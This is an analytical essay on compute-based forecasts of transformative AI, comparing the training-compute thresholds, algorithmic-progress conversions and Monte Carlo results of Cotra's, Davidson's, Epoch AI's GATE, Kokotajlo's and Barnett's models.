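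Epoch AI could have converted the figure without describing how, but the numbers make this unlikely. The top of its range for the threshold, 1e41, is exactly Cotra's central estimate for the evolution anchor in 2020 terms. Also, if 1e36.5 were already in 2025 terms, the original figure would have been about 1e37 with a fourfold improvement in algorithms, or about 1e39 with a 240-fold improvement. Davidson puts Cotra's median at 1e35, so neither would be a natural reading of her central estimate.

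The base year also matters for GATE's limit on algorithmic progress. One of Epoch AI's arguments for that limit relies on Davidson's 12 orders of magnitude of possible improvement. But Davidson counts from 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE's limit applies to improvement after 2025, and some of the 12 orders of magnitude had already been achieved by then. The mismatch matters less here than it does for the threshold, because Epoch AI based its default limit on a different argument.

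### How large the error could be

The size of the error depends on how fast algorithms improved between 2020 and 2025. Davidson's assumption that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years gives two doublings, or a factor of 4. If efficiency instead tripled every year, the factor is 3^5, or about 240. The table shows how these and some intermediate rates change GATE's threshold and the share of tasks that its automation function gives at 1e33 effective FLOP.

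| Algorithmic efficiency, 2020 to 2025 | Improvement over five years | 1e36.5 FLOP in 2025 terms | Tasks automated at 1e33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | None | 1e36.5 | 47% |
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 4 times | 1e35.9 | 54% |
| Doubles every 16 months | 13 times | 1e35.4 | 60% |
| Doubles every year | 32 times | 1e35.0 | 65% |
| Triples every year | About 240 times | 1e34.1 | 78% |

The evidence in *GATE* points to the lower half of the table. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given result halved every nine or 16 months in image recognition and every eight months in language models. It concludes that requirements halve about once a year. GATE's starting rate of software progress, a continuous 70% a year, is also equivalent to one doubling a year. By Epoch AI's estimate, a threshold of 1e36.5 in 2020 terms should have become about 1e35.

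With algorithms at GATE's limit, the 2025 hardware for a year-long training run would cost about $10 trillion at 1e35 FLOP and $1.3 trillion at 1e34.1 FLOP, instead of $300 trillion.

The missing conversion adds to the difference between Epoch AI's threshold and the median of roughly 3e34 FLOP that Cotra's weights suggest. Dividing that median by 32 gives about 1e33 FLOP, the lowest threshold Epoch AI lets users choose.

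Epoch AI's choice of the gap between the start of automation and its completion may have a similar problem. *GATE* notes that, on current trends, compute grows by five orders of magnitude in a decade, which would take the largest training run to about 1e30.5 FLOP. Epoch AI therefore set the gap at 55% of the distance to the threshold, so that automation starts to rise at about that level. This trend is a factor of 3.2 a year, close to the growth of physical compute alone. If it leaves out better algorithms, Epoch AI has compared a physical quantity with an effective one. Effective compute growing tenfold a year would reach 1e30.5 FLOP in about five years instead of ten.

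### Assumed and measured growth

Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 report card on Davidson's model and names its author as John Crox. The report card compared the growth that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with five years of data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it had grown about 10.7 times a year.

The report card divides growth in effective compute into four factors: spending, computation per dollar, the length of training runs and algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and computation per dollar, but they left out the lengthening of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year. The measured improvement was 200% a year, a tripling each year.

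| Annual growth | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest run | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The figure of 2.8 is the assumed total divided by the assumed progress in algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7. Longer training runs probably explain much of the rest. The assumed total is higher than the roughly 2.3 times a year in Davidson's summary of Cotra's trends, perhaps because it includes the rapid growth in spending she expected up to 2025. If 2.3 is the fairer comparison, the forecasters underestimated growth by even more.

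Cotra had warned that this part of her forecast was weak, writing in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study, covered only six models. They trained each model until it matched the 2012 system AlexNet, and the newest needed about a 44th as much compute as AlexNet. Cotra also cited a 13-month halving time for software that solves a type of optimisation problem, and a colleague's reading of a study of six fields, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Her own estimate, a halving time of about 30 months, was near the slow end of this evidence.

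Astral Codex Ten argues that the AlexNet benchmark understated progress, whereas Cotra thought narrow benchmarks like it exaggerated progress. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while the most advanced systems still had more room to improve. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of later research, measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. If so, a more accurate halving time for AlexNet would not have corrected Cotra's forecast.

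Faster growth brings the model's dates forward considerably. Astral Codex Ten reports that Crox got an AGI date of 2030 when he recalculated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, similarly reports in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that updated data on compute and algorithms move the median in Davidson's model to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group gives the original prediction as 2040, three years earlier than Davidson's published median, but the shift is large from either date.

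The AI Futures Project also reports that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters. A model can therefore give an early date despite a high threshold. Heavy early spending by GATE's planner may offset some of the delay from an unconverted threshold. Agreement between the dates from GATE and the updated Davidson model is therefore weak evidence that either threshold is right.

### Errors in the threshold and errors in speed

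A forecast can be too late because the threshold is too high or because effective compute grows faster than expected. If growth is constant,

Years to threshold = log₁₀(R / E) / log₁₀(g)

where E is the effective compute of the largest run at the start and g is the factor by which it grows each year. An error in R changes the distance, and an error in g changes the speed.

Astral Codex Ten puts the training compute of GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, at about 1e23 FLOP. Davidson's threshold of 1e36 FLOP was 13 orders of magnitude higher. The table starts from these figures and changes one thing at a time.

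| Calculation | Annual growth | Distance (orders of magnitude) | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed growth | 3.6 times | 13 | 2043 |
| Measured growth in physical compute only | 4.7 times | 13 | 2039 |
| Measured progress in algorithms only | 8.3 times | 13 | 2034 |
| Both measured rates | 10.7 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Assumed growth, threshold 240 times lower | 3.6 times | 10.6 | 2039 |

The first date matches Davidson's median by coincidence, because his model includes help from AI and changes in growth that this calculation leaves out. The comparison between rows is more useful. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the date by nine years, which supports Astral Codex Ten's view that correcting this one parameter would have made the forecast nearly right. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 240 moves the date by only about four years. Moving it from 2043 to 2033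 by changing the threshold alone would require a threshold about a million times lower.

Measured growth shows that the forecasters got the speed wrong, but it does not test their threshold. If someone updates only the model's growth rates and gets 2030, that date still depends on the original threshold. If they also change the threshold to fit what AI can already do, the new date combines two corrections.

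The same estimate of algorithmic progress can affect both the compute threshold and how fast effective compute approaches it. In a model that starts in 2020 and uses 2020 terms throughout, faster progress only makes effective compute grow faster. In a model that starts in 2025, the modeler has to adjust the threshold for progress up to that year and then make a separate assumption about later progress. Underestimating algorithmic progress in such a model makes the threshold too high and the growth of effective compute too slow.

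Past growth may also be a poor guide to future growth. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth will soon slow as developers reach limits on chip production, investment, hiring or energy. Longer training runs can't add to growth indefinitely either. A three-month run that became 30% longer each year would last a year after a little over five years. Ten years of growth at 10.7 times a year would multiply effective compute by about 20 billion. The measured rate is therefore more reliable for correcting the forecasts for the early 2020s than for predicting the 2030s.

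Faster progress in algorithms makes Davidson's thresholds easier to test. GATE's figure for the largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5e25 physical FLOP. If algorithms had improved fourfold since 2020, that run would equal 2e26 FLOP in 2020 terms. This is below 1e27, the lowest level at which Davidson thought AI might do 20% of cognitive tasks, so weak performance at that size would be little evidence about his thresholds. If algorithms had improved 240-fold, the same run would equal about 1e28. If effective compute then grew 10.7-fold a year, the largest run would reach 1e30 in about two years. Davidson's best-guess curve has AI doing only about 1% of tasks at that point. If AI could readily do much more, the threshold or the gap would be wrong, even if the growth rate was right.

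### Whether algorithmic progress is a single multiplier

All these conversions treat better algorithms as a multiplier on compute. According to Epoch AI's documentation for GATE, this requires AI developers to be indifferent between doubling software efficiency and doubling computation. The approach has some support. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective finds that the relationship between compute and performance has mostly held since 2020, and that no new paradigm has replaced the one Cotra assumed. Leading AI companies also use effective compute in their planning. But any such multiplier depends on the task. If software for a particular logic problem became 300 times better, one operation with the new software would be worth 300 with the old on that problem, and perhaps far fewer on another.

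In *GATE*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some improvements reduce the compute needed for existing abilities without adding new ones. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model to reproduce what a larger one can do. This might cut the compute needed for an existing ability a hundredfold without reducing the compute needed to train a more capable model for the first time. If much of the measured progress since 2020 were of this kind, dividing the AGI threshold by 240 would lower it too far.

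New designs can make new tasks possible while saving little compute on old ones. Cotra's 2020 report distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs that make an almost impossible training run feasible. A multiplier based on familiar tasks would miss most of the benefit of such a breakthrough. In *GATE*, Epoch AI accepts that automation could therefore come earlier or later than its single measure implies, but considers the two kinds of progress too poorly understood to model separately.

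GATE applies the same multiplier to running AI as to training it. A technique that reduces the compute needed to run finished AI systems would therefore count as progress towards training more capable ones, even though it might not help with training. Epoch AI's documentation also includes better data in software efficiency, while Davidson's model leaves data out. An effective FLOP could therefore mean different things in two models with the same base year.

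The amount of compute an innovation saves can also depend on the size of the model. Davidson's reviewer raised this objection by comparing LSTMs with transformers. *GATE* gives a simpler example, in which an innovation might save a factor of two when training a model with 1e5 parameters and a factor of ten with 1e15. If the saving rises steadily between those sizes on a logarithmic scale, it is about 4.5 times at 1e10 parameters and about nine times at 3e14, Cotra's estimate for a transformative model. Measuring the innovation at 1e10 parameters would therefore underestimate its value for the transformative model by a factor of two. Ten such innovations would produce an error of a factor of about a thousand, which is more than the difference between the largest conversion in GATE's case and no conversion.

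These numbers are only an illustration, and some improvements may instead become less useful at larger scales. Nobody has trained a model with close to 1e36 effective FLOP, so researchers must estimate progress from much smaller runs. Converting GATE's threshold using a 30- to 240-fold improvement between 2020 and 2025 is better than assuming no improvement, but applying that range at 1e36 FLOP assumes that the savings measured at around 1e25 stay the same across 11 more orders of magnitude.

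## How uncertainty about the threshold passes into dates and takeoff speeds

If the training requirement is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, the date when AI reaches it is uncertain too. To estimate by how much, Davidson used a Monte Carlo analysis, running the Full Takeoff Model 10,000 times, each time with randomly drawn values for the training requirement, effective FLOP gap, growth rate of investment and other inputs. The share of runs that reach full automation by a given year is the probability of reaching it by then, provided the model and the input distributions are right.

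### How Davidson drew the inputs

Davidson drew the training requirement from Cotra's adjusted distribution. For each of the other inputs, he chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, with each half spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the three values were 2, 10 and 1,000, half the draws would fall between 2 and 10, a quarter between 10 and 100, and a quarter between 100 and 1,000. The best guess is therefore the median, and no draw can fall outside the conservative and aggressive values.

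He also made some of the inputs rise and fall together:

- Growth in spending is strongly correlated across areas of AI, such as software research and hardware research.
- A higher training requirement tends to come with a wider gap.
- A lower training requirement tends to come with faster growth in investment, which would be starting from a lower base.

These correlations make extreme results more common. If the inputs were independent, a low requirement would often be paired with a wide gap or slow investment, and their effects on takeoff would partly cancel out. In a footnote to the version Open Philanthropy published, Davidson says he probably overestimated the correlations. The fixed ranges for the other inputs make extreme results less common, because they rule out extreme values, and he doesn't say which effect is larger.

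### The distribution of dates and takeoff speeds

The model's website gives the full results on a page called *Monte Carlo analysis*.

| Percentile | Year AI could automate 20% of tasks | Year AI could automate 100% of tasks | Length of takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 7.6 |
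| 90% | 2088.2 | 2100 or later | 12.5 |

The dates for full automation are lopsided, with the 10th percentile about 14 years before the median and the 80th percentile 27 years after it. One reason is that spending can't keep growing faster than the economy forever. Once spending reaches its limits, each further order of magnitude of compute takes longer.

Subtracting one median date from the other gives five years, not 2.9, because the run with the median value for one quantity may not have the median value for another, and because the takeoff column leaves out some of the runs.

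The median takeoff is also shorter than the five years in Davidson's best-guess run, although the median requirement is about the same. A narrower median gap accounts for about one year of the difference. Most of the rest comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the wider economy. In runs where it is easier, AI already does much of the research by the time it can automate 20% of tasks in general, so progress is fast from the start of takeoff. The median takeoff is longer, at 4.3 years, when measured on research tasks alone.

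Other ways of measuring takeoff give similar medians. According to *Monte Carlo analysis*, growth in world output takes 2.4 years to rise from 5% to 20% a year, and AI takes 2.1 years to go from doubling the world's cognitive output to multiplying it by ten. Davidson's arbitrary choice of 20% as a starting point therefore matters less than it might seem to, at least within this model.

### What the 2100 condition hides

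The takeoff column covers only runs that reach full automation before 2100. About 89% of the 10,000 runs do, so the column leaves out roughly 1,100. The dates include those runs as "2100 or later".

The missing model runs are probably not typical. Davidson argues that it is hard for AI short of AGI to have a huge economic impact decades before AGI unless the training requirement is extremely high. Such an impact would attract investment and speed up research, so the largest training run would grow enough to meet a moderate requirement within about ten years. Very slow takeoffs therefore need very high requirements, and model runs with very high requirements are the most likely to fail to reach AGI by 2100.

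Assuming that all the missing runs had takeoffs longer than 12.5 years gives a rough upper limit on their effect. Across all runs, the 80th percentile would then be about 12.5 years instead of 7.6, and the median would be roughly 3.5 years instead of 2.9. The probability of a takeoff longer than 12.5 years would rise from 10% to about 20%.

The effect is probably smaller, since a run could start its takeoff in 2098 and still finish within a few years. In between 1% and 10% of runs, AI cannot automate even 20% of tasks by 2100. Some of these are presumably among the 4% of cases in which AGI needs more compute than evolution used, and in those cases takeoff may never happen. The condition therefore should not change the median much, but it could have more effect on the probability of a slow takeoff.

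### Lowering the median requirement to 1e31

Some readers thought Davidson's median requirement of 1e36 FLOP was high. In a comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, one of them guessed, from impression rather than a survey, that the middle 70% of AI safety researchers would put it between 1e29 and 1e33 FLOP. If the guess is right, Davidson's median is an outlier.

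Davidson repeated the analysis using a distribution with a median of about 1e31.

| Percentile | Year AI could automate 100% of tasks | Length of takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2028.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2033.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2044.1 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2054.9 | 6.1 |

Lowering the median requirement by a factor of 100,000 brings the median date forward by 9.6 years, or about two years for each order of magnitude. It also shortens the median takeoff by about 40%. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap, and developers would start takeoff with more scope to increase the share of the world's chips used in their largest training run.

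The dates are also less spread out, with 17 years between the 10th and 80th percentiles, compared with 41 in the original analysis. Fewer than 10% of runs have no date by 2100, so the takeoff figures leave out fewer slow cases than before. The drop from 2.9 years to 1.7 therefore probably understates how much the lower requirement speeds up takeoff.

The effect is much weaker for research tasks, where the median takeoff falls only from 4.3 to 3.7 years and the 20th percentile stays at 2.2. Knowing the training requirement would therefore help less in predicting how quickly AI takes over AI research than in predicting takeoff across the whole economy.

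### Which inputs matter most

Davidson also varied one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value, holding the others fixed. He ranked the most important inputs for takeoff speed as follows:

1. the training requirement for AGI
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much progress slows when more researchers work in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
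6. how much the remaining human tasks hold back research
7. how far developers can make up for less training by running AI for longer

The two highest-ranked inputs are the one Davidson inherited from Cotra and the one whose size depends on it. An input can rank highly because the model responds strongly to it or because its range is wide. The training compute requirement is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so it could have a large effect even if the model responds weakly to it.

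The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* pointed out another weakness in the method. The effect of one input can depend on the values of the others, so testing it only at their default values may mislead. For instance, a requirement of 1e30 FLOP with the default gap of four orders of magnitude implies that AI could already do far more than it could in 2022. The reviewer suggested averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, measuring how pairs of inputs interact, and calculating the correlation between each input and the results across all the Monte Carlo runs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the website, calls the sensitivity analysis "superficial". The top two places look secure given the 1e31 rerun, but the order lower down is less certain.

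### How three thresholds translate into dates

Cotra's and Davidson's methods respond differently to the same change, as another comparison shows. Davidson calculated dates for three training requirements, pairing each with a gap he considered suitable. The 20% thresholds below follow from his figures.

| Requirement for AGI (FLOP) | Gap (orders of magnitude) | 20% threshold (FLOP) | Cotra's method | Full Takeoff Model |
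|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 | 1e30 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 4 | 1e32 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 6 | 1e33 | 2062 | 2050 |

When the compute threshold varies over six orders of magnitude, the dates from Cotra's method span 19 years and those from the Full Takeoff Model span 12. That is about three years per order of magnitude for Cotra and two for Davidson, which matches his 1e31 rerun. The columns have slightly different targets, since Cotra's dates are for transformative AI and Davidson's are for AGI, which he assumes needs ten times as much compute.

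The last row may contain an error. Davidson's table gives the difference between the two dates as eight years, but 2050 and 2062 are 12 years apart. If the eight-year difference is right and the Full Takeoff Model's date should be 2054, its dates span 16 years instead of 12. If Cotra's date should be 2058, her dates span 15 years instead of 19. In both cases the Full Takeoff Model still has the narrower spread, but only by three years.

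Feedback from automation can explain the narrowing. When the requirement rises from 1e36 to 1e39, the threshold for automating 20% of tasks rises only tenfold. AI therefore begins to speed up research and increase output not much later than it would under the lower requirement, which offsets some of the increase. But this effect depends on the wider gap Davidson chose for the last row.

The simplified calculation with two growth rates shows how much the assumed gap to AGI matters. Suppose AGI is 9, 12 or 15 orders of magnitude away, and the largest training run grows by half an order of magnitude a year before the 20% mark and by one a year after it.

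| Distance to AGI (orders of magnitude) | Years with no speed-up | Years with gaps of 3, 4 and 6 | Years with a gap of 4 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| 12 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 30 | 24 | 26 |
| Spread | 12 | 9 | 12 |

With a constant gap, feedback brings every date forward by the same amount and doesn't narrow the spread. The full model is more complicated because growth keeps accelerating and training budgets keep growing quickly at levels where Cotra's slow down. Both could narrow the spread even if the gap stayed constant. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, and someone who doubts that harder AGI means a wider gap should expect the dates to be more sensitive to the threshold than these three rows suggest.

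### Why the training requirement was exempt from resampling

Davidson redrew any inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, but he left the training requirement alone because Cotra had already assigned less probability to low requirements.

Davidson wanted to avoid counting the same evidence twice. For example, suppose the requirement is equally likely to be low or high, and half of the draws with a low requirement imply too much automation. Discarding those draws entirely would lower the probability of a low requirement from one half to one third. But if Cotra had already lowered it to one half because AI was still so limited, discarding the draws would count that observation again. Redrawing only the other inputs leaves the probability at one half.

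The evidence then affects the other inputs instead, particularly the gap. A draw with a low requirement is kept only if its gap is narrow enough that existing systems could not achieve partial automation. The median gap therefore falls from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which by itself shortens the median takeoff from about five years to about four.

The double-counting argument is sound but limited, because the two adjustments use somewhat different evidence. Cotra's adjustment reflected the absence of AI with a transformative or at least massive effect. It reduced only the probability below 1e27 FLOP, which becomes 1e28 after Davidson's tenfold increase for AGI. Davidson's test is stricter because it rejects draws in which AI could do even 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, the model puts the 1% threshold six orders of magnitude below the AGI requirement.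 A 3e24 FLOP training run, the size of PaLM's, would therefore reach that threshold if AGI needed less than about 3e30 FLOP.

The lack of automation in 2022 was therefore evidence against requirements between 1e28 and 3e30, but Cotra had not used it in her reduction. Using it would probably have changed the median date only a little, because most of her probability lies above that range. It would have affected the earliest dates and the fastest takeoffs more.

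In his strongest case for a slow takeoff, Davidson suggests using the gap to set a lower limit on the training requirement, instead of using the requirement to set an upper limit on the gap. He cites a finding by the research group AI Impacts that AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and checkers. If the gap for paid work is similarly wide, AGI must be further away than the low end of Cotra's distribution allows. The slow progress in games has other explanations, such as slower investment in game-playing programs and the inclusion of amateurs in the human range. But even if the gap is probably wide, the lack of automation can't count against a low requirement in the simulation; it can only force that requirement to pair with a narrow gap.

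This problem grows as newer evidence arrives. If algorithms improved about 240-fold between 2020 and 2025, the largest training run at the start of 2025 was equivalent to about 1e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If someone reran the analysis from that point, kept Davidson's exemption and judged that AI could still do no more than 1% of tasks, a draw with a requirement of 1e30 FLOP would survive only if AI could go from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it with less than about 20 times as much compute, a gap of 1.3 orders of magnitude. Many people would find it easier to believe that 1e30 was too low than that the gap was this small.

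If evidence showed that AI could do much more at that level of compute than Davidson's curve implies, high requirements should become less likely, but the exemption prevents that update too. The reader who guessed at safety researchers' views called Cotra's weighting "an arbitrary choice which should be updated given recent evidence". Cotra did give reasons for each weight, but a fixed copy of the distribution can't reflect anything learned after 2020.

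*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggested ways to test the model, such as starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, or finding surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The reviewer wasn't enthusiastic about any of these ideas, partly because Davidson had probably chosen some inputs to fit the past. Even a good test would improve the forecasts only to a limited extent if the most important input couldn't be changed.

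### How GATE treats the same uncertainty

Each simulation in GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, uses one threshold, which is 1e36.5 effective FLOP by default. Users can try other values between 1e33 and 1e41, and can also load parameter sets for the 5th percentile, the median or the 95th percentile.

Those sets of parameters do not produce the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. If three inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are at or beyond their 95th percentiles is 1 in 8,000, and GATE has dozens of inputs. Correlations between inputs would make the combination more likely, but a scenario with every input at its 95th percentile is still far more extreme than a 95th percentile result. This range of scenarios shows what the model can produce, but not how likely each result is.

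*GATE* also describes an optional setting for uncertainty among investors. With it on, the planner no longer knows the automation curve in advance, but considers several possible curves (five by default), each with a probability that the user chooses. One curve leads to full automation. The others follow it up to a certain share of tasks and then stop rising, however much compute anyone adds.

Suppose the planner thinks automation might stop at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of tasks, or continue to 100%, and gives each possibility a 20% chance. Once AI can do more than 30%, the planner rules out the first curve and the other four have a 25% chance each. After AI passes 90%, only full automation is left. In general, the new probability of each remaining curve is

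P(curve) / sum of P over the curves that still fit the observations.

This uncertainty tends to delay investment. A risk-averse planner is less willing to give up consumption for chips that might never automate the most valuable work, and even without risk aversion, the expected return on those chips is lower.

All the curves have the same starting point and slope, however, so the planner knows that full automation, if possible, takes 1e36.5 effective FLOP. In Davidson's analysis this threshold varies from run to run, but investors in the model don't plan around that uncertainty. Neither model includes investors who know that full automation is possible but are unsure whether it needs 1e33 or 1e39 FLOP.

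Epoch AI justifies this restriction by arguing that the data would quickly let the planner rule out any curve with a different shape. That is true only once the curves separate. With GATE's default settings, automation begins to rise at about 10^30.6 effective FLOP, and with a threshold ten times higher, it begins at about 10^31. Below 10^30.6, the two curves give exactly the same share of automated tasks, so the planner can't learn from observations which is right. That range includes the early years, when the planner is already investing heavily in anticipation of full automation.

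Even after the curves separate, real investors would find them hard to tell apart. At 1e33 effective FLOP, AI can do 47% of tasks with the default threshold and 38% with a threshold ten times higher. The planner in GATE observes these shares exactly, but there is no agreed way to measure them in the real economy, let alone to within a few percentage points. Doubt about the threshold could therefore hold back investment for much longer than Epoch AI's argument suggests.

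### Whether agreement between the models counts as support

Cotra's method, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE all reach their targets well before 2100 at their central settings. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be, because all three depend on Cotra's estimate of the training requirement. If that estimate is too high, all three give dates that are too late, other things being equal.

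Statistics offers a way to see how much this matters. Suppose each model's date has an error from the shared threshold, with a standard deviation of eight years, and an independent error from everything else, with a standard deviation of six. The standard deviation of the average of n models is then

√(8² + 6²/n).

The uncertainty is 10 years for one model, about 9.1 for two and about 8.2 for ten. It never falls below eight years, however many models use the same threshold. The numbers are only an illustration, but adding models never removes the part of the error that they all share.

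The models share more than the threshold. GATE takes from Davidson the idea of the effective FLOP gap, his method for estimating the physical limits of chips, and his figure of 5.2 for the returns to hardware research. Epoch AI also coded the Full Takeoff Model. The two models' figures for the returns to software research are more plausibly independent. Both are about 1.25, but *GATE* cites a later study by Ege Erdil and colleagues that covered several fields, including computer vision and computer chess.

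If Davidson's fixed trigger for investment and GATE's planner led to similar results, there would be less reason to think that the results depended on either treatment of investment, even though both models used the same threshold. That agreement would support the step from a threshold to a date, where the two models differ.

Epoch AI's decision to take the threshold from Cotra rather than another source is only weak support for her estimate. *GATE* calls the figure highly uncertain and lists the training requirement among the inputs for which evidence is limited. The best available number can still be inaccurate, and Epoch AI did not estimate the requirement a second way to check it.

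Even the central thresholds are hard to compare, because their base years differ. A fairer comparison would convert both to the same base year and then run each model at several thresholds. If the two models gave similar dates at every threshold, that would be good evidence about how thresholds translate into dates. It would not be evidence for any particular threshold, since the models would agree as closely at 1e31 as at 1e36.

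## Other ways of setting the threshold in scenarios and timelines models

Cotra's distribution is a single input in Davidson's simulation, so anyone who disagrees with it can enter a different number. Forecasters have derived other numbers from a different reading of her anchors, the scaling laws of language models, and AI's measured performance on long tasks.

### Kokotajlo's requirement of 3e29 FLOP

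In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario describing the next five years on his median timeline. He wrote it with the biological anchors framework in mind and a median training requirement of 3e29 FLOP, about three million times lower than Davidson's 1e36.

When Davidson's model came out in 2023, Kokotajlo explained how to reproduce his own view in it. He started from the best-guess settings and changed three, calling the last two changes optional.

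| Setting | Davidson's best guess | Kokotajlo's value |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 1e36 FLOP | 3e29 FLOP |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 orders of magnitude | 2 orders of magnitude |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 2.5 |

In the resulting run, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway growth begins in mid-2028, about when he had expected it.

At this training requirement, the gap almost has to be smaller. Davidson's curve puts the threshold for about 1% of tasks one and a half gaps below full automation. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, that threshold would be 3e23 FLOP, a tenth of what Google used to train PaLM, and the AI of 2022 should already have been doing a noticeable amount of paid work. With a gap of two, it would be 3e26 FLOP. The higher software returns are a separate judgement by Kokotajlo, who thought 2.5 fitted the evidence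 on algorithmic progress better than Davidson's deliberately cautious figure.

3e29 falls between Cotra's lifetime anchor (1e28) and her short-horizon network (1e31). An even mixture of those two would have a median of about 3e29 if both distributions were equally wide, but Cotra gave them only a quarter of her weight. Kokotajlo's choice therefore replaces her opinion about the anchors with his, without removing any uncertainty from the framework. The match with his scenario isn't independent support, since he later told readers of the AI Futures Project that he had written the scenario almost entirely from intuition.

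One advantage of a low requirement is that it can be tested sooner. At the measured growth rates, with algorithms tripling in efficiency each year, the largest training run would have passed 3e29 FLOP in 2020 terms around the middle of 2026. If efficiency only doubled each year, it would pass that level in 2027. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues still thought that even the full automation of coding was in the future. So either 3e29 is too low, or the measured gains in efficiency overstate how much algorithms have reduced the compute needed for AGI.

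### A requirement from scaling laws

Matthew Barnett wanted to avoid the anchors altogether. His *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) criticises Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. The technical report behind the post, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), adds that models based on biological milestones are hard to test because they usually predict only human-level AI and nothing before it.

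Barnett's method, which he calls the Direct Approach, asks how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert could not tell from a person's. It starts with a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, α and β are constants. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because human writing is not perfectly predictable.

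The excess loss, Δ = L − E, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution of text. Statisticians call this distance the KL-divergence. It is also the average amount of evidence each token gives a perfect judge who is trying to work out whether a person or the model wrote the text. If the judge starts at even odds and stops at a confidence of γ, the expected number of tokens needed is about

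(2γ − 1) × ln[γ / (1 − γ)] / Δ

To reach 90% confidence, a perfect judge would need 1.76/Δ tokens, where Δ is the model's excess loss. Chinchilla, the language model Hoffmann and colleagues trained, has an excess loss of about 0.24 by their formula, so the judge would need only about seven tokens.

Human judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply the number of tokens by a slowdown factor, s, which gives

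k = 1.76 × s / Δ

Here k is the length of text over which the model passes for human. Barnett suggests guessing s from experience. Someone who thinks Chinchilla could reason coherently over the length of a tweet, but not a short blog post, should choose s between 10 and 50.

The remaining choice is how long a text the task requires. Barnett's example is scientific research, for which he suggests the length of a paper, roughly 3,000 to 10,000 words. Once k and s are chosen, the formula gives the excess loss the model must reach, and the scaling law gives the combination of parameters (N) and data (D) that reaches it with the least compute. The training compute is then 6 × N × D.

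The method relies on the inference that if an expert cannot distinguish a model's research papers from a scientist's, the model must be able to do whatever writing them requires. A model could also have that ability and still write distinguishable papers, just as a program can play Go better than any person but in a recognisably inhuman style. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat the result as a soft upper bound on the compute requirement.

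### How wide the new estimate is

The method replaces Cotra's estimates of brains, genomes and evolution with two quantities, the slowdown and the length of text. Between the 15th and 85th percentiles, Barnett and Besiroglu's estimates range from about 10 to 289 for the slowdown and from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens for the length. The table shows the training compute, calculated with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, when one quantity varies and the other stays at its median.

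| Quantity varied | At its 15th percentile | At its median | At its 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of text | 4e29 FLOP | 1e35 FLOP | 3e40 FLOP |
| Slowdown factor | 7e39 FLOP | 1e35 FLOP | 2e30 FLOP |

The results are this sensitive because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. For a model to pass for human over ten times as much text, its excess loss must fall to a tenth, which by this scaling law takes about three million times the compute. Cotra's range of horizons is far wider than Barnett's range of lengths, but in her formula a tenfold longer horizon multiplies compute by only ten.

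If the two quantities vary independently, the middle 70% of the results covers about 14 orders of magnitude, which is no narrower than the spread Barnett had criticised. Like Cotra, he and Besiroglu have to reduce the probability they assign to amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI.

The method offers a better prospect of reducing the uncertainty. Researchers could measure the slowdown factor by asking people to distinguish a model's writing from human writing and comparing their accuracy with a perfect judge's, whereas nobody can run a comparable experiment on the computation in animal evolution.

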